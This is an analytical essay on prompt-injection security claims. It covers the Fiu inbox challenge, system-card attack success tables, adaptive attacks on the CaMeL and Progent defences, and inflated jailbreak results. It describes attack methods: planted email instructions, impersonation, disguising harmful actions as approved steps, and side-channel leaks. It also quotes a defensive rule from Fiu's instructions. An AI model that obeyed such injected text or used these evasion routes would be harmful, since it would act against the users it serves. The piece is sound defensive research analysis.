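Suppose vendors make 100 claims about security in a year, and 20 of them turn out to be false. A false claim makes a good blog post, so outsiders write about 18 of the 20. A claim that holds up gives them little to write about, so they cover only four of the other 80. Someone who follows the subject in the press then reads about 22 claims, 18 of them false, and concludes that vendors are wrong about four times in five, when the true rate is one in five.

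A selection effect probably explains some of the record. People remember Godement's "That's exactly it", Davidad's forecast and Wu's "pretty much mitigated every attack" because somebody proved them wrong or nearly did. These cases show that well-informed people can be badly overconfident, but not how often they are.

Selection can also hide failures. A security claim may survive because nobody competent has tried to break it, and a criminal who does break it has good reason to keep quiet. Companies also choose what to publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents released with leading models in spring 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of work and showed how the rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score, from a test that used known attacks, and Google gave none. Nobody can disprove a figure that a company hasn't published, so the list of broken claims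 will over-represent the companies that disclose the most.

The retest of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because the team chose the defences first and reported the result for every one. The defences are still not a random sample, and the team may have picked ones they expected to break.

For a fair sample, somebody would have to collect the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could record every security claim in a given year's product launches, safety documents and conference papers, noting exactly what was promised and how confidently. The same independent attackers would then spend the same amount of time and money on each claim, and publish their failures as well as their successes. Claims too vague to test would be counted separately. A hundred claims would easily be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 20 per cent from one of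 80. Nobody seems to have done this, so any statement about how often practitioners are wrong is partly a guess.

### An inbox that 2,000 people attacked

The best-known result in the defenders' favour comes from Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge. In February 2026 he gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address, posted the address on the forum Hacker News and invited strangers to try to make Fiu reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent, and used Claude Opus 4.6. Fiu's main protection was about 15 lines of instructions.

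In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. People posed as auditors and administrators, and one claimed to be the agent, Fiu, writing from the future. Another sent 20 variations in four minutes. According to Willison (2026), the total had reached 6,000 attempts by June, none of which leaked the secret.

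GPT-3 readily followed planted instructions in 2022, so this is a large change. It is hard to reconcile with the view that a stranger can always persuade a model to do anything.

Irarrázaval acknowledged the limits. Fiu hardly ever replied, because replies cost money, so attackers learned almost nothing from their failures. Most made a single attempt. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

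Fiu also had unusually good reason to suspect an attack. In *HackMyClaw*, a Hacker News thread that hentrep (2026) started, a commenter pointed out that Fiu read many emails together, so a subtle attack would arrive alongside crude ones asking for the same file. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the test. After about 500 emails, Fiu wrote in its notes that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Dana's assistant would get one malicious newsletter among a dozen legitimate messages, and nothing else in the inbox would suggest an attack.

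Another limit is that nobody measured whether Fiu was still useful. Its instructions told it never to run commands or send data in response to anything in an email. An assistant that follows that rule perfectly can be no help to somebody who wants it to do what Tom's email asks.

The same model did much worse when it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own tests that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in that setting. Given 200 attempts, the attacker got through in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts. Irarrázaval's result is therefore good evidence of how cautiously Opus 4.6 reads email, but not of how it would behave in another job.

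### Current attack success rates

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is unusually detailed about prompt injection. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the card's figures describe a model one version old.

OpenAI publishes less detail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI uses as an automated attacker. OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), correspond to failure rates of 0.01 per cent for direct attacks and 2.87 per cent for indirect ones. If the two sets of tests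 were alike, the failure rate fell by about four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones.

| Model and setting | How the test worked | Attacks that succeeded | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 37 scenarios; known attacks that had worked on several models | 0.1% with one try; 1.0% with 15 | Not reported |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 40 scenarios, 200 tries each; automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% of tries; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
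| Fable 5.1, coding | The same, with a stronger attacker | 56.87% of tries; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer | 14 scenarios, 200 tries each; attacker optimised on them | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each; attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of tries; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |
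| GPT-6 Sol, direct attacks | OpenAI's own evaluation | 0.01% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks | OpenAI's own evaluation | 2.87% | Not reported |

The computer-use result is the clearest sign of progress. In February, Anthropic reported that the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of scenarios. That matches 11 of 14, so the test was probably the same size as the later one. Seven months later, the attacker succeeded in two of 14. The attacker may have changed in the meantime, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

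The two coding results point the other way. Gray Swan, the company that supplied the automated attacker, trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the attacker's success rate rose from about 9 to 57 per cent against Fable 5.1, and from under 3 to 91 per cent against Claude Opus 5. Weeks earlier, Boris Cherny had called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", which fairly described the test results Anthropic had then. The extra safeguards cut the 91 per cent to 18, but the new attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

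Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know exactly what the victim's agent will be doing and risks discovery with every failure. These differences are a reasonable argument against treating 57 per cent as the risk to an ordinary user, but they are less reassuring for a widely used product, because an attacker can practise on their own copy.

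In the harder coding test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack hijacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A guardrail meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks had sent about 64 per cent of the requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, but it may have faced easier attacks, because the guardrail had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Users get the whole system, and here a defence against jailbreaks seems to have made prompt injection easier. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction.

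Even the low rates depend on how recently the test was updated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. In September Anthropic put it at 4.8 per cent, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported. The test had also begun to include answers from the fallback model, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

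The Decoder based its headline on zero successes in 129 browser scenarios. The evidence supports Schneier's (2026) title, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, much better. Anthropic warns in its September card that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security" and reports a 91 per cent failure rate for one of its own models, so at least some practitioners at Anthropic did not underestimate the problem.

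### Attackers exaggerate too

People who break defences have reputations and products to promote, and some of their results have been inflated. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined how researchers scored jailbreaks. Many papers reported success rates near 100 per cent, but their scoring often gave credit to answers of little use. When the team scored how specific and useful the answers were, many jailbreaks looked far less effective. They also found that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make it less capable, so the model complied but gave poor answers.

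Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured that loss more directly in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). It's hard to grade instructions for a weapon without building one, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent.

The same doubt arose over Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had examined examples from a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken the model. The company concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its findings aren't conclusive. But a screenshot of a forbidden-looking answer is also weak evidence, particularly when the system passes some requests to another model.

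Figures can also grow as people repeat them. Willison wrote that Rehberger claimed his attack on auto mode worked 80 per cent of the time, but that figure matches only the most successful of the three variants. The rate across all three was 67 per cent.

Inflated attack results weaken the claim that practitioners underestimate the problem, but much more for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Deciding whether a jailbroken answer is dangerous takes judgement, while anyone can check whether an agent sent an email or ran a program. Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt injection defences on simulated tasks that can be checked this way. Davies's team counted only jailbreaks that reliably produced accurate harmful information, so its results don't depend on generous scoring either.

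### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Some designers never trusted the model to resist prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known system that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send the budget to the address in Tom's latest email. In CaMeL, one model is given only Dana's request and writes a short program that finds Tom's latest email, extracts an address, fetches the budget and sends it there. A second model reads Tom's email and returns the address, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program. If somebody has planted an instruction in the email to forward Dana's bank statements, the statements aren't sent, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it was never given the email.

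The planted text could still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before sending the budget, the software checks whether the person at that address may read it. If not, it can stop or ask Dana.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of CaMeL's original tests. With the defence, the agent completed 77 per cent of its tasks, compared with 84 per cent without it, and used nearly three times as much text. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

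CaMeL's designers showed that it can still leak information indirectly. For example, an attacker can make the program fail only if a secret has a certain value, then watch for the failure. The designers also didn't try to prevent misleading text, so the garden centre could still get a false statement into Dana's morning summary, and she might act on it.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the developers of these systems had tested them mostly with fixed attacks, as the developers of the 12 broken defences had. In June 2026, Narisetty's team published an adaptive test of one such system, Progent, but they did not test CaMeL.

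Progent checks each action an agent tries to take against a list of rules and blocks whatever the rules don't allow. Software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task goes on. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model by making the harmful action look like a routine step the user had already approved. They ran the test three times with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks from AgentDojo.

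| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded: Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded: office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed: average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up under adaptive attack, unlike any of the 12 defences in the earlier retest. But the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, and the researchers suspect that by making their wording gentler to get past the rule-writer, they also made the agent less likely to obey it. The low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In banking, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers dismiss this rise as within one standard deviation, but it is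 larger than either of the standard deviations they report.

They didn't try an optimised attack, or one that does damage using only actions the rules permit. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle, but they call the result preliminary.

Progent made about 15 times as many calls to a model and cut the share of completed tasks by two-fifths. The loss was worst in office tasks, where the share fell from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent, even though no attack there had worked on the undefended agent. In banking it didn't fall at all. A better model might write better rules, so these results may not apply to a commercial product. CaMeL's loss was much smaller, but it was tested with a far stronger model, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the two designs.

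Fogel gave some examples of containment failing in practice. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it contained every command the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Dana's request to do whatever Tom asks in his email is still a problem for these designs too.

People who build these systems know how easily a model can be fooled, but they may have underestimated how easily an attacker can get round the software they rely on instead. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode and Claude's sandboxes both depend on judging which routes an attacker could use, and Anthropic has got this wrong at least once, with the approved address in Claude Cowork.

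### Where the charge fits

The criticism best fits the researchers who, mainly from 2023 to 2025, designed prompts, special training and detectors to stop injection attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. Their claims were measurable, and outsiders who tested the same defences found much higher rates. Selection may make such failures look more common than they were, but it doesn't explain the difference between a reported rate of 2 per cent and a retested rate of 96 per cent.

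Guardrail vendors who promise to catch nearly everything underestimate the problem, unless they know better and are being dishonest. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have underestimated it in particular remarks, usually made on stage, on social media or to a reporter. The engineers at the same companies who wrote the cautious technical documents did not, and neither did Willison or the NCSC, who doubted from early on that there would be a complete fix. Most of the independent developers interviewed in China had hardly thought about prompt injection, so they had neither underestimated nor correctly estimated how hard it is to stop.

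The typical mistake has also changed. In 2022 and 2023, optimists hoped for a way to separate instructions from data that would end the whole class of attacks. OpenAI had publicly given up on that by the end of 2025. In 2026, optimists mostly generalize from a real result, such as no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios or in 720 attempts on Claude Code, to attacks that nobody tested.

More modest claims have held up well. For example, people who expected training to make prompt injection rarer were right, at least when attackers don't tailor their attacks to the particular model.
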